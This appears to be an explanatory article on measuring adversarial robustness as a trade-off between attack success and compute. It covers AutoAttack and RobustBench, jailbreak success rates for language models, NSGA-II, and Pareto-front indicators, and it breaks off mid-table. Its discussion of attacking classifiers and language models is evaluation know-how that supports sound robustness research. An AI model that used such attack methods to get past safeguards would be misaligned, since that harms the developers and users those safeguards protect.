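# Reporting adversarial robustness as a trade-off between attack success and compute cost

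## Adversarial attacks and the single robustness score

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct or acceptable outputs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking the model. They run a program that searches for a version of each test input on which the model fails, then count the failures. Benchmarks usually publish one number per model and rank the models by it.

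The robustness score depends on how long the attack program searched. An attack with a thousand tries per input generally finds more failures than the same attack with ten, but more tries use more computing time or money. A benchmark could instead report how the attack success rate changes with the time or money used, much as engineers with competing goals report a set of best trade-offs. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how the single score is produced.

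### Adversarial examples and threat models

Adversarial attacks are best studied in image classification. A classifier computes a score for each class on a fixed list and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial example closely resembles an ordinary input, but someone has altered it so that the classifier gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls making such inputs an evasion attack, which happens after training.

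Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. Let x be an image that the classifier correctly labels as class c, and let g_k(z) be its score for class k on an altered image z. Then z is an adversarial example for x if

arg max_k g_k(z) ≠ c, d(x, z) ≤ ε, and z is a valid image.

Here d is a distance between images and ε is the perturbation size, the furthest the attacker may move from the original. Some limit is necessary because an attacker without one could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the model's new label would be correct.

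The distance is nearly always a norm of the change, z − x. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 is the number of values changed. For an image of three values and a change of (0.02, 0, −0.01), ℓ∞ is 0.02, ℓ2 is about 0.022, ℓ1 is 0.03 and ℓ0 is 2. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. At a limit of 0.5, the attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guess (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*).

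The norm and ε are one part of a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues define as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, and can therefore compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels most increases the classifier's error. A black-box attacker can only send queries and look at the outputs, and grey-box attacks lie between the two. Evaluators of defences mostly assume white-box access, following the old security principle that a system should stay safe even when its design is public.

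The attacker's access to the model also affects how much compute an attack needs. On standard image datasets with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. They concede that real attackers rarely stay within such a limit, but defend the convention because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

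### How AutoAttack and RobustBench produce a score

Two measures summarise an attack on a set of images. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs the classifier still labels correctly after the attack has tried to change them, and attack success rate is the share on which the attack gets the failure it seeks. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025), in *AttackBench*, write the success rate of an attack a as

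ASR_a(ε) = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[d_x ≤ ε],

where D is the test set, d_x is the size of the change with which the attack fooled the classifier on image x, and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack counts as a success at distance zero, so robust accuracy is simply one minus this rate.

The standard attack used in the formula is AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with settings fixed in advance. Croce and Hein built it because researchers who tested their own defences often tuned the attacks badly and so reported more robustness than the defences had.

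- **APGD with cross-entropy loss.** This white-box attack moves the image a step along the gradient, pulls it back if it has left the permitted region, and repeats this 100 times. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. Cross-entropy is the usual training measure of error, and its gradient can vanish when a classifier is very confident.
- **APGD with a ratio loss.** The procedure is the same, but the measure of error is a ratio of differences between class scores, so that a defence cannot blunt the attack by scaling all its scores up. It aims at nine likely wrong classes in turn.
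- **FAB.** This white-box attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again for nine target classes.
- **Square Attack.** This black-box attack makes random changes and uses no gradients. It gets one run of 5,000 queries.

The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones, and the model's score is the share of images that survives all four. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for three published defences on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ limit of about 8/255. The classifiers come from Carmon and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues. The middle rows show the share of images that survives each attack when it runs alone on every image.

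| Accuracy left (%) | Carmon | Pang | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.69 | 93.52 | 79.28 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 61.74 | 89.48 | 39.99 |
| APGD, ratio loss | 59.54 | 0.00 | 32.34 |
| FAB | 60.12 | 0.00 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 66.63 | 35.82 | 20.44 |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 59.53 | 0.00 | 18.50 |
| Developers' own figure | 62.5 | 31.4 | 52.4 |

The attacks have similar success rates on the Carmon classifier. On the Pang classifier, the first attack rarely succeeds and the second always does. FAB never succeeds against the Xiao classifier, where the black-box attack is the most successful. An evaluator who used only one of these attacks could have reported very different robustness scores for the Pang and Xiao classifiers, depending on the attack.

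*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to every submitted classifier and ranks the classifiers by the result. The leaderboard fixes ε at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 for ℓ∞ on the much larger ImageNet dataset. It also lists a "best known" robust accuracy, for cases where another attack has reduced accuracy further. The top CIFAR-10 model in the paper had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack and a best known figure of 66.56%. The benchmark excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random components or an internal optimisation loop, because these features can make standard attacks fail without making the classifier harder to fool.

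### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that a classifier is vulnerable, because anyone can run the altered image through it and see the wrong label. A failed attack shows only that one method, with a certain amount of effort, found no such image. Robustness is a claim about every permitted change to an image, and there are far too many to try. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

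Croce and colleagues accordingly define true robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under all permitted changes. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which in practice means that no known method does it efficiently for large models. What an evaluator measures is an upper bound:

true robust accuracy at ε ≤ measured robust accuracy at ε.

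A better attack can lower a classifier's measured robust accuracy, but not its true robust accuracy. For example, the Xiao classifier's developers reported 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then lowered it to 7.40% just by running Square Attack, which was already part of AutoAttack, from 30 random starting points instead of one. The case led them to add a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the white-box attacks. Square Attack has less information about the classifier than those attacks, so it should not do better.

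This was an extreme case, but overestimates were common. Croce and Hein tested 49 classifiers without random components. For all but one, they got a lower robustness score than the developers had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 points.

Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for a given image, that no change within ε alters the label. For one classifier of handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the certified lower bound is 93.32% and AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 93.96%, leaving a gap of 0.64 points. The gap is usually wider because the lower bounds are often much too low, especially for classifiers not trained for certification. RobustBench reports only upper bounds.

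Ranking models by upper bounds can put them in the wrong order. If one model scores 60% and another 55%, the second may have the higher true value if the attack suited it better. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of AutoAttack in *Adversarial Frontiers*, because a high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack and the procedure cannot distinguish between them.

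### Success rates for language models

Attackers usually try to make a language model answer a request that its developer wants it to refuse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why the image set-up does not apply here. With images, whether an output is wrong depends on the input, so the attacker has to stay close to the original. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the prompt, so there is no natural ε, and researchers almost always leave the space of inputs unbounded.

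Success is also harder to recognise for language models than for image classifiers, because a judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful rather than check whether two labels match. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines attack success rate for language models as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a simple text-matching rule or another language model. Rando and colleagues note that many automatic judges count any answer short of a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A weak attack still makes a language model look safer than it is, but a lenient judge can make it look more dangerous. Therefore, unlike for images, one minus the reported success rate is not a strict upper bound on robustness.

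The success rate also depends on how many tries count as one attack. If each try at a request independently has a 10% chance of succeeding, allowing ten tries raises the success rate from 10% to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this sort of mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A larger sample would not fix the comparison.

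Most studies therefore state the number of queries they allow. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, write the success rate of an attack π on a model M within λ queries as

R(M, π, λ) = (1/N) · Σ 1[trial i succeeds within λ queries],

where N is the number of trials. They also give a small example of what a fixed λ conceals. One model complies with a request at once. Another resists nine attempts and complies on the tenth. If both behave this way on every request, each has a success rate of 100% at λ = 10, and a benchmark with that cut-off reports a tie. At λ = 9 the same two models would score 100% and 0%. Over a hundred requests the attacker needs 100 queries against the first model and 1,000 against the second.

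### Three quantities behind one figure

A "stronger" attack on a classifier can mean one that is allowed to make a larger change to the input or one that succeeds more often. The attack's success rate, ASR(ε, b), depends on the size of the change allowed, ε, and the budget, b, which is the compute, queries, time or money the attack may use. A headline figure is this success rate, or one minus it, at a single choice of ε and b. AutoAttack, for example, uses the leaderboard's value of ε and sets b through its 100 iterations per white-box run and its 5,000 queries. Headline figures for language models have no ε and fix only the number of queries.

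Evaluators can also fix the success rate and the compute budget, then measure the perturbation size. Cinà and colleagues treat the search for an adversarial example as a problem with two objectives, maximising the classifier's error and minimising the perturbation. Some attacks fix the perturbation size and maximise the error. Others, such as FAB, look for the smallest perturbation that works, and their results are usually summarised by the median, the size at which half the attacks succeed. *AttackBench* limits compute by capping the number of forward and backward passes through the model.

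Varying ε at a fixed budget gives a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, and Scionis and colleagues report that rankings change along it. Varying the budget at a fixed ε gives a curve of success against cost. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting both, but they wanted the second mainly to check that the attack had finished. If doubling the iterations still raises the success rate, it has not, and the evaluator should keep running it until the curve goes flat. On this view, only the success rate on the flat part of the curve is of interest.

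In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue that a defence is not more robust merely because an adversarial example takes ten seconds to make against it rather than one. They considered it meaningless to restrict an attacker artificially to fewer than several thousand iterations. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead start from a tradition in computer security that rates a system by its work factor, the computational effort needed to break it. They argue that real attackers have finite budgets and weigh cost against gain.

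The disagreement is largely about scale. Nine extra seconds will not deter an attacker who needs a single adversarial image, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner are surely right about that case. A tenfold difference matters more to an attacker who pays for every query and has thousands of requests to make, because the money may run out long before the attack's success rate levels off.

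## How NSGA-II finds and keeps a set of trade-offs

An evaluator who wants an attack to succeed often and use little compute has two conflicting goals. Engineers often have conflicting goals too, such as making a part both light and strong. In multi-objective optimisation, they search for a set of good compromises and leave the final choice to a person, who may know things the formulas leave out. Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II), the best-known method for finding such a set. NSGA-II and its successor, NSGA-III, have more than 60,000 citations between them, according to *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization* (2026).

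### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose that each option x has m objective values, f_1(x) to f_m(x), and that larger is better for all of them. Option x dominates option y if

f_i(x) ≥ f_i(y) for every i, and f_i(x) > f_i(y) for at least one i.

A quantity that should be small, such as compute cost, gets a minus sign so that higher values are always better. One attack dominates another if it uses no more compute, succeeds at least as often, and is better on at least one of the two. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates, though the term sometimes refers to the objective values of those options instead.

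This definition leaves many pairs of options unordered. For example, if one attack takes 1,000 passes and succeeds on 30% of images, and another takes 5,000 passes and succeeds on 55%, neither dominates the other. Which is better depends on how much a pass costs the attacker, but an evaluator can work out the Pareto front without knowing that.

The table shows seven invented configurations of an attack on one classifier. The last column shows which front NSGA-II would assign each one to.

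| Configuration | Thousand passes | Success (%) | Configurations that dominate it | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | none | 1 |
| B | 2 | 42 | none | 1 |
| C | 4 | 40 | B | 2 |
| D | 5 | 55 | none | 1 |
| E | 10 | 55 | D | 2 |
| F | 20 | 61 | none | 1 |
| G | 12 | 50 | D, E | 3 |

The Pareto front of these seven configurations is {A, B, D, F}. An eighth configuration could dominate any of these four.

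### Sorting a population into fronts

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes new ones by recombining and randomly altering the old, and retains the better ones. With a single objective, "better" means a higher score. NSGA-II ranks solutions that have several scores each, mainly by dominance.

The program compares every pair of solutions. For each solution, it records the number of others that dominate it, called the domination count, and a list of the solutions it dominates. Solutions with a count of zero form the first front. For each member of the first front, the program then subtracts one from the count of every solution on that member's list. Solutions whose counts fall to zero form the second front, and the process repeats until every solution has a front.

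In the example, C and E start with a count of 1 and G with a count of 2. B's list contains C, and D's list contains E and G, so processing the first front lowers C and E to 0 and G to 1. C and E therefore form the second front. E's list also contains G, so G's count then drops to 0 and G forms the third front alone.

The original NSGA repeated its comparisons for each front, whereas this procedure compares each pair of solutions only once and then updates the counts. Deb and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case of N solutions in N fronts, this reduces the number of comparisons from the order of mN³ to the order of mN², where m is the number of objectives. For a population of 100, that lowers the worst case by a factor of about 100. The new procedure uses more memory because the program has to store the lists.

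### Crowding distance and the crowded comparison

Dominance cannot separate two members of the same front. NSGA-II prefers the one with more empty space around it, so that the population spreads along the whole front instead of bunching in one place. It measures the space by the crowding distance. For each objective i, the program sorts the front by f_i and finds the neighbours of x on either side, x_i⁻ and x_i⁺. Then

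CD(x) = Σ_i |f_i(x_i⁺) − f_i(x_i⁻)| / (f_i^max − f_i^min),

where the denominator is the range of objective i within the front. A solution at either end of any of these sorted lists gets an infinite distance, which protects the extremes. With two objectives, the crowding distance is the width plus the height of the rectangle whose corners are the two neighbours, after rescaling both axes to run from 0 to 1.

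On the front {A, B, D, F}, cost runs from 1 to 20, a range of 19, and success from 30 to 61, a range of 31. A and F are at the ends and get infinite distances. For the other two,

CD(B) = (5 − 1)/19 + (55 − 30)/31 ≈ 0.21 + 0.81 = 1.02

CD(D) = (20 − 2)/19 + (61 − 42)/31 ≈ 0.95 + 0.61 = 1.56.

The crowded comparison combines the two measures. It ranks solutions in earlier fronts higher and, within the same front, ranks those with larger crowding distances higher. D therefore ranks above B, and B ranks above E whatever E's crowding distance.

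The original NSGA kept its population spread out with a method called sharing, in which solutions closer together than a set distance reduced each other's fitness. The user had to choose that distance, and the spread depended heavily on the choice. NSGA-II instead uses crowding distance, which has no parameter for the user to set.

### Merging parents and offspring

The original NSGA also had no elitism, so it could lose good solutions it had already found. NSGA-II prevents this by making parents compete with their offspring. Each generation has five steps.

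1. The program picks pairs of solutions from the N parents and uses the crowded comparison to decide which of each pair may reproduce.
2. It recombines and mutates the winners to make N offspring.
3. It merges parents and offspring into one population of 2N and sorts this into fronts.
4. It fills the N places in the next generation with whole fronts, starting with the first, for as long as they fit.
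5. When a front does not fit, it gives the remaining places to that front's members with the largest crowding distances.

A parent on the first front survives unless an offspring dominates it or the front has more members than there are places. In the example, if there are four places, the program keeps the whole first front and doesn't need crowding distance. If only three places remain, it keeps A, D and F and drops B.

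### The comparison with PAES and SPEA

Deb and colleagues compared NSGA-II with two other elitist algorithms. PAES (Pareto-archived evolution strategy) produces one offspring from one parent at a time and compares it with an archive of the best solutions so far. SPEA (strength-Pareto evolutionary algorithm) stores non-dominated solutions in a second, external population. They tested the algorithms on nine artificial problems with two objectives each and let every algorithm evaluate at most 25,000 candidate solutions.

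They used two metrics. The convergence metric, Υ, is the average distance from each solution found to the nearest of 500 evenly spaced points on the true Pareto front, so smaller is better. The diversity metric, Δ, measures how evenly the solutions cover the front:

Δ = (d_f + d_l + Σ|d_i − d̄|) / (d_f + d_l + (N − 1)·d̄).

Here the d_i are the gaps between consecutive solutions, d̄ is their average, and d_f and d_l are the distances from the outermost solutions to the two ends of the front. A set of equally spaced solutions that reaches both ends scores zero.

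Deb and colleagues report that NSGA-II had the best spread on all nine problems and PAES the worst. NSGA-II also came closer to the true front on most of them, but PAES did better on ZDT3 and ZDT6. On ZDT4, which has 21⁹ false fronts where a search can get stuck, NSGA-II failed to reach the true front until Deb and colleagues changed its mutation setting.

These results are good evidence for the algorithm, but they come from one fixed budget. When Deb and colleagues doubled the number of generations, NSGA-II's results on ZDT3 and ZDT4 improved, but they did not do the same for the other two algorithms. The convergence metric also works only when the true front is known. The front can be known for artificial test problems but not for attacks on a classifier, where nobody knows the best possible success rate for a given number of passes.

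### Which parts suit a report

A benchmark that reports attack success against compute could use the dominance filter unchanged. Dropping C, E and G from the example loses nothing for a reader who wants to know what an attacker can achieve, because B uses less compute than C and is more successful, and D is at least as good as E and G on both measures. The filter also gives the same result whether compute is on a linear or logarithmic scale, since it depends only on which of two values is larger.

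A robustness report should not apply the crowding rule. NSGA-II needs the rule because its population is limited in size, and keeping two similar solutions slows exploration. A published table can include every non-dominated configuration. If a report applied the rule and dropped B, a reader interested in an attacker limited to 4,000 passes would see A, with a success rate of 30%, as the best configuration within that limit, even though the evaluator had measured 42% for B.

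The choice of B over D also depends partly on the scale used for cost. F's high cost stretches the cost axis, which makes the gaps around B look small. On a logarithmic cost scale, the crowding distances are nearly equal, at 1.34 for B and 1.38 for D.

### Three or more objectives

If an evaluator adds a third objective, such as perturbation size, dominance works as before, but crowding distance can become badly misleading. With two objectives, sorting a front from best to worst on one also sorts it from worst to best on the other. A, B, D and F are in order of both cost and success, so each has the same neighbours in both sorted lists. With three or more objectives, a solution can have different neighbours in every list, and those neighbours may be far from it on all the other objectives.

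Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, illustrate this with five solutions to a problem with four objectives:

| Solution | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Objective 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99 | 101 | 0 | 200 |
| Second | 101 | 99 | 0 | 200 |
| Third | 0 | 200 | 99 | 101 |
| Fourth | 0 | 200 | 101 | 99 |
| Fifth | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first four solutions form two pairs of near-duplicates, and the fifth is far from all of them. NSGA-II would drop the fifth, although it would be more sensible to drop one of the near-duplicates. On every objective, the fifth solution lies between two values that differ by only 2, out of a range of 101, so its crowding distance is 4 × 2/101, or about 0.08. Every other solution gets at least 0.98 from each objective alone.

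They also proved that the problem can be severe even on OneMinMax, one of the easiest problems of its kind. A solution is a string of n zeros and ones, divided into blocks, and each block has one objective that counts its zeros and another that counts its ones. No string dominates any other, so the algorithm only has to collect all the possible combinations of counts. With overwhelming probability, NSGA-II still misses a constant fraction of the Pareto front for an exponentially long time. This holds for any fixed number of objectives from three upwards, and for populations up to any fixed multiple of the front's size.

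The proof is simple and relies on ties. When many solutions have the same value on an objective, only those at the two ends of the tied group have a neighbour with a different value, so that objective adds nothing to the crowding distance of the others. For strings of length 40 and four objectives, the front has 441 points and each objective has 21 possible values, so at most 2 × 21 × 4 = 168 solutions can have a crowding distance above zero. If the population is four times the size of the front, the merged population contains 3,528 solutions. At least 3,360 of them have a crowding distance of zero, and NSGA-II discards 1,764 of these at random. In each generation, some points on the front lose every solution that represented them.

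In experiments on this case, Zheng and Doerr found that NSGA-II's coverage of the front rose quickly, then stalled. Even a population of 112,896 did not cover all 441 points within 1,000 generations. GSEMO, a much cruder algorithm that keeps one solution for every non-dominated set of values it has found, covered the whole front after about 88,000 evaluations on average. The smallest NSGA-II population had not covered it after 1.76 million. Zheng and Doerr concede that there is little evidence that GSEMO works well on practical problems, but its result here supports keeping every non-dominated point in a search, as in a report, if there is room.

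Doerr, Korkotashvili and Krejca (2024), in *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem*, proved the same kind of failure on a problem where most solutions are dominated, for any even number of objectives from four upwards. The failure is therefore not limited to problems like OneMinMax, where every possible solution is on the front.

A small change to the formula repairs the fault. Zheng, Gao and Doerr (2024), in *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II*, propose a "truthful" crowding distance, which measures gaps across all the objectives at once. The distance between two solutions x and y becomes

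d(x, y) = Σ_a |f_a(x) − f_a(y)| / (f_a^max − f_a^min).

To compute the truthful crowding distance of a solution x, the program sorts the front from best to worst on each objective and finds the smallest distance from x to any solution earlier in each list. The score is the sum of these smallest distances, or infinity if x comes first in any list. A solution therefore scores low only if another solution is close to it. The isolated solution in the five-point example scores 8 instead of 0.08. The scores of the seven attack configurations, which have only two objectives, stay the same, with B at 1.02 and D at 1.56.

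Zheng and colleagues proved that NSGA-II with this measure finds the full front of OneMinMax and three other standard test problems in polynomial time if the population is at least as large as the front. The measure takes longer to compute than the original, but no longer than the sorting into fronts that NSGA-II already does. Other algorithms avoid the problem by replacing crowding distance altogether. SMS-EMOA uses hypervolume, the volume that a set of points dominates. NSGA-III uses fixed reference points spread over the objective space. It repeatedly picks a solution near the reference point with the fewest selected solutions so far (*Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III*, 2025).

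### Evolutionary algorithms as attacks

Researchers in adversarial robustness use algorithms of this family, but mostly to make attacks rather than to report on them. Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020), in *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, describe their work as the first of this kind. Each candidate solution is a change to one image, and the objectives include the classifier's confidence in the correct label and the size of the change. Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, search for small changes that affect few pixels. The resulting fronts describe how a particular image can fool a classifier, and compute cost is not one of the objectives.

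In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) search over attack procedures instead of images. They use NSGA-II to find sequences of attacks that have a high success rate against text classifiers and change few words, with the number of queries capped. They then select one compromise from the resulting Pareto front and use it in all later tests.

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to trading attack success against compute. It uses NSGA-II to search for combinations of attacks on image classifiers that leave low robust accuracy and need few gradient evaluations. However, it merges the two goals into one score, with a coefficient α that sets the weight of compute relative to success, and the search returns only the procedure with the best score.

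Which of the seven configurations is best then depends on α. If the score is the success rate in percentage points minus α times the cost in thousands of passes, F has the highest score when α is below 0.4, D when it is between 0.4 and about 4.3, B from there up to 12, and A above 12. Some non-dominated configurations never have the highest score. If E succeeded on 56% of images instead of 55%, it would join the Pareto front, but for every α either D or F would still score higher.

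## Comparing Pareto fronts and reducing them to numbers

A weight such as α picks one configuration from one front. Comparing defended models in a robustness benchmark requires comparing whole fronts, because each model has its own front of attacks. Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms have the same problem, because each algorithm returns a set of solutions. For years they mostly plotted the sets and judged them by eye. They have since devised hundreds of scores and studied what information the scores lose.

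### When one set is better than another

*Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) extends dominance from single options to sets. One option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective. A set P weakly dominates a set Q if, for every option in Q, some option in P weakly dominates it. P is better than Q if P weakly dominates Q but Q does not weakly dominate P. If neither set weakly dominates the other, they are incomparable.

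Among the seven attack configurations, {A, B, D, F} is better than {A, D, F} because it adds B to the same options. It is also better than {C, E, G} because B or D dominates each of those. "Better" means better for the attacker, so the safer of two classifiers has the worse attack front.

Fronts that cross are incomparable. They cross when one classifier is easier to attack with little compute and the other is easier to attack with a lot.

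### Pareto compliance

A quality indicator is a function that assigns a number to one set (a unary indicator) or to a pair of sets (a binary indicator). In *Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator Achieving Pareto Compliance by Integration*, Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2024) call a unary indicator Pareto-compliant if a better set always gets a better score, and weakly Pareto-compliant if a better set never gets a worse score. However, Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, use "Pareto compliant" for the weaker property.

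Some popular indicators lack even the weaker property. Generational distance, like the convergence metric Υ that Deb and colleagues used, averages the distances from a set's points to the true Pareto front. Suppose both objectives are to be minimized and the true front consists of (1, 0) and (0, 10). The point (2, 5) dominates (3, 9), but its generational distance is √26, or about 5.1, while that of (3, 9) is √10, or about 3.2. The dominated point gets the better score because it lies near (0, 10).

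Li and colleagues describe a fix that counts only the objectives on which a point is worse than the front. The distances then become 2 and 3, in the right order.

### Hypervolume

The most widely used compliant indicator is hypervolume, the size of the region that a set dominates, up to a chosen reference point. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define it for objectives that should be small. With larger values better, as in the definition of dominance above, it is

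HV_r(P) = volume of {z : r ≤ z ≤ p for some p in P},

where r is the reference point and the inequalities hold on every objective. The reference point stands for a poor outcome, and a point that is worse than r on any objective adds nothing.

For attacks, a natural reference point combines zero success with some maximum cost, or cap. The hypervolume is then the area under the cost–success frontier, the curve that gives the highest success rate any tested attack reaches at or below each cost. With a cap of 25,000 passes, the front {A, B, D, F} has an area of

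30 × (2 − 1) + 42 × (5 − 2) + 55 × (20 − 5) + 61 × (25 − 20) = 1,286,

in percentage points times thousands of passes. Without B the area falls to 1,250. Adding C, E or G leaves it at 1,286.

Hypervolume is strictly Pareto-compliant because every new non-dominated point inside the reference region adds area. For a long time, hypervolume and its variants were the only indicators known to have this property. Schäpermeier and Kerschke showed that the R2 indicator also has it when computed exactly. For each weighting of the objectives, R2 takes the best value in the set, then averages these values over all weightings. It requires an ideal reference point instead of the poor one used for hypervolume, and the obvious ideal for attacks is 100% success with no compute.

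Compliance guarantees that P has a higher hypervolume than Q if P is better, but the converse does not hold. A higher hypervolume for P establishes only that Q is not better than P, because the two sets may be incomparable. Zitzler and colleagues knew of no other unary indicator that could establish even this for every pair in which one set is better.

The size of a hypervolume is also hard to interpret. Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018), in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, point out that one cannot tell from the volume alone how closely a set approximates the front. For test problems with a known front, *Adaptive Surrogate-Based Strategy for Accelerating Convergence Speed* (2026) reports hypervolume as a percentage of the true front's. For attacks, an evaluator can instead divide by the largest possible area. In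 the example, that area is 2,500, and the front covers 51% of it.

### The additive epsilon indicator

A binary indicator can detect exactly when one set is better than another. The additive epsilon indicator of P relative to Q is the smallest amount that, added to every objective value in P, would make P weakly dominate Q. (The name comes from the Greek letter for that amount, which has nothing to do with perturbation size.) With larger values better,

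I₊(P, Q) = max over q in Q of min over p in P of max over i of (q_i − p_i).

P is better than Q exactly when I₊(P, Q) ≤ 0 and I₊(Q, P) > 0. If both numbers are positive, the sets are incomparable.

Comparing ten models with this indicator takes 90 numbers instead of ten, and those numbers might not produce a ranking. The indicator also adds the same amount to compute and to attack success, so an evaluator has to put the two on a common scale first. The choice of scale affects the size of the numbers but never their signs.

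In *Dominance Move*, Li and Yao (2017) criticise the indicator because its value depends on a single objective of a single pair of solutions. In their example, where smaller is better, one solution scores 0 on nine objectives and 1 on the tenth, while another scores 1 on the nine and 0 on the tenth. The first solution is better on nine of the ten objectives, yet the indicator is 1 in both directions.

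### What no finite list of scores can decide

An evaluator might hope to get the same result from several unary scores, such as one for closeness to the front and another for spread. Zitzler and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general. Suppose that there are at least two objectives and that their values can be any real numbers. Take any finite list of unary indicators, I = (I_1, …, I_k), and any rule E that looks at the scores of two sets and answers yes or no. Then it cannot be true that

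E(I(P), I(Q)) = yes if and only if P is better than Q

for all sets P and Q whose members do not dominate one another.

The proof is a counting argument. Take a straight line along which every gain on one objective is an equal loss on another. No point on it dominates any other, so every subset of the line is a possible front. Suppose two different subsets had the same scores. Unless both are single points, one of them, P, has several members, including a point z that the other, Q, lacks. P is better than {z}, so the rule must return yes for P and {z}. Since Q has the same scores as P, the rule must also return yes for Q and {z}, which is wrong because Q and {z} are incomparable. A similar argument covers two single points. Every subset therefore needs its own list of scores, but a line has more subsets than there are lists of k real numbers.

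The theorem relies on sets of unlimited size, but a benchmark tests only finitely many attacks. Zitzler and colleagues show that a single number is enough if no set has more than a fixed number of points, because one can string together the digits of all the coordinates. The resulting number is a compressed copy of the front, and a higher value does not mean a better set.

They also proved that at least as many scores as objectives are needed to capture weak dominance, so that one set weakly dominates another exactly when it does at least as well on every score. This holds even if each set contains only one point. With two objectives, one score is not enough because it always places one of two attacks at least level with the other, even when neither dominates. A benchmark that reduces cost and success to one number will therefore rank some models that dominance leaves unranked.

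The main theorem does not apply to the empirical attainment function, which amounts to an infinite list of scores, one for each point in the objective space.

### Moving the reference point

How hypervolume ranks incomparable sets can depend on the reference point. Li and Yao give an example with two sets, P and Q, and two objectives to minimize. With the reference point at (11, 9), the hypervolume is 44 for P and 40 for Q. With the reference point at (10, 11), it is 48 for P and 49 for Q.

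Li and colleagues give another example, in which the cause is easier to see. One set contains only the extremes (0, 5) and (5, 0), while the other contains the compromises (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). With the reference point at (6, 6), the extremes cover an area of 11 and the compromises 19, but at (11, 11) they cover 96 and 94. For a reference point (r, r) with r at least 5, the areas are r² − 25 for the extremes and r² − 2r − 5 for the compromises, so the extremes have the larger area once r exceeds 10. Moving the reference point away adds long strips of area along both axes, and the extremes gain more from these because each has a value of zero on one objective.

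Such reversals can happen only between incomparable sets, such as fronts that cross, because hypervolume never ranks a worse set above a better one.

Li and colleagues report that the field has no agreed rule for setting the reference point. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses a common rule, which places the point a tenth of the range beyond the worst value on each objective. *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) takes the worst point any method proposed in any run, adds 1% for most of its benchmarks, and publishes the resulting coordinates.

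If the rule depends on the results, a new submission to a leaderboard could move the reference point and reorder the models already listed. A cap fixed in advance avoids this, but it can hide differences between models. If every successful attack on a model needs more compute than the cap allows, the model's area is zero, the same as for a model that no attack can break.

### Scoring two defences by area

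Suppose attacks break defence X 60% of the time with 1 or more units of compute. They never break defence Y with fewer than 10 units, but they break it 70% of the time with 10 or more. X's attack front is the single point (1, 60%) and Y's is (10, 70%), and neither point dominates the other.

The table gives the area under each frontier for three choices of axis and cap. A smaller area means a safer defence.

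| Cost axis | Cap | Area for X | Area for Y | Safer by area |
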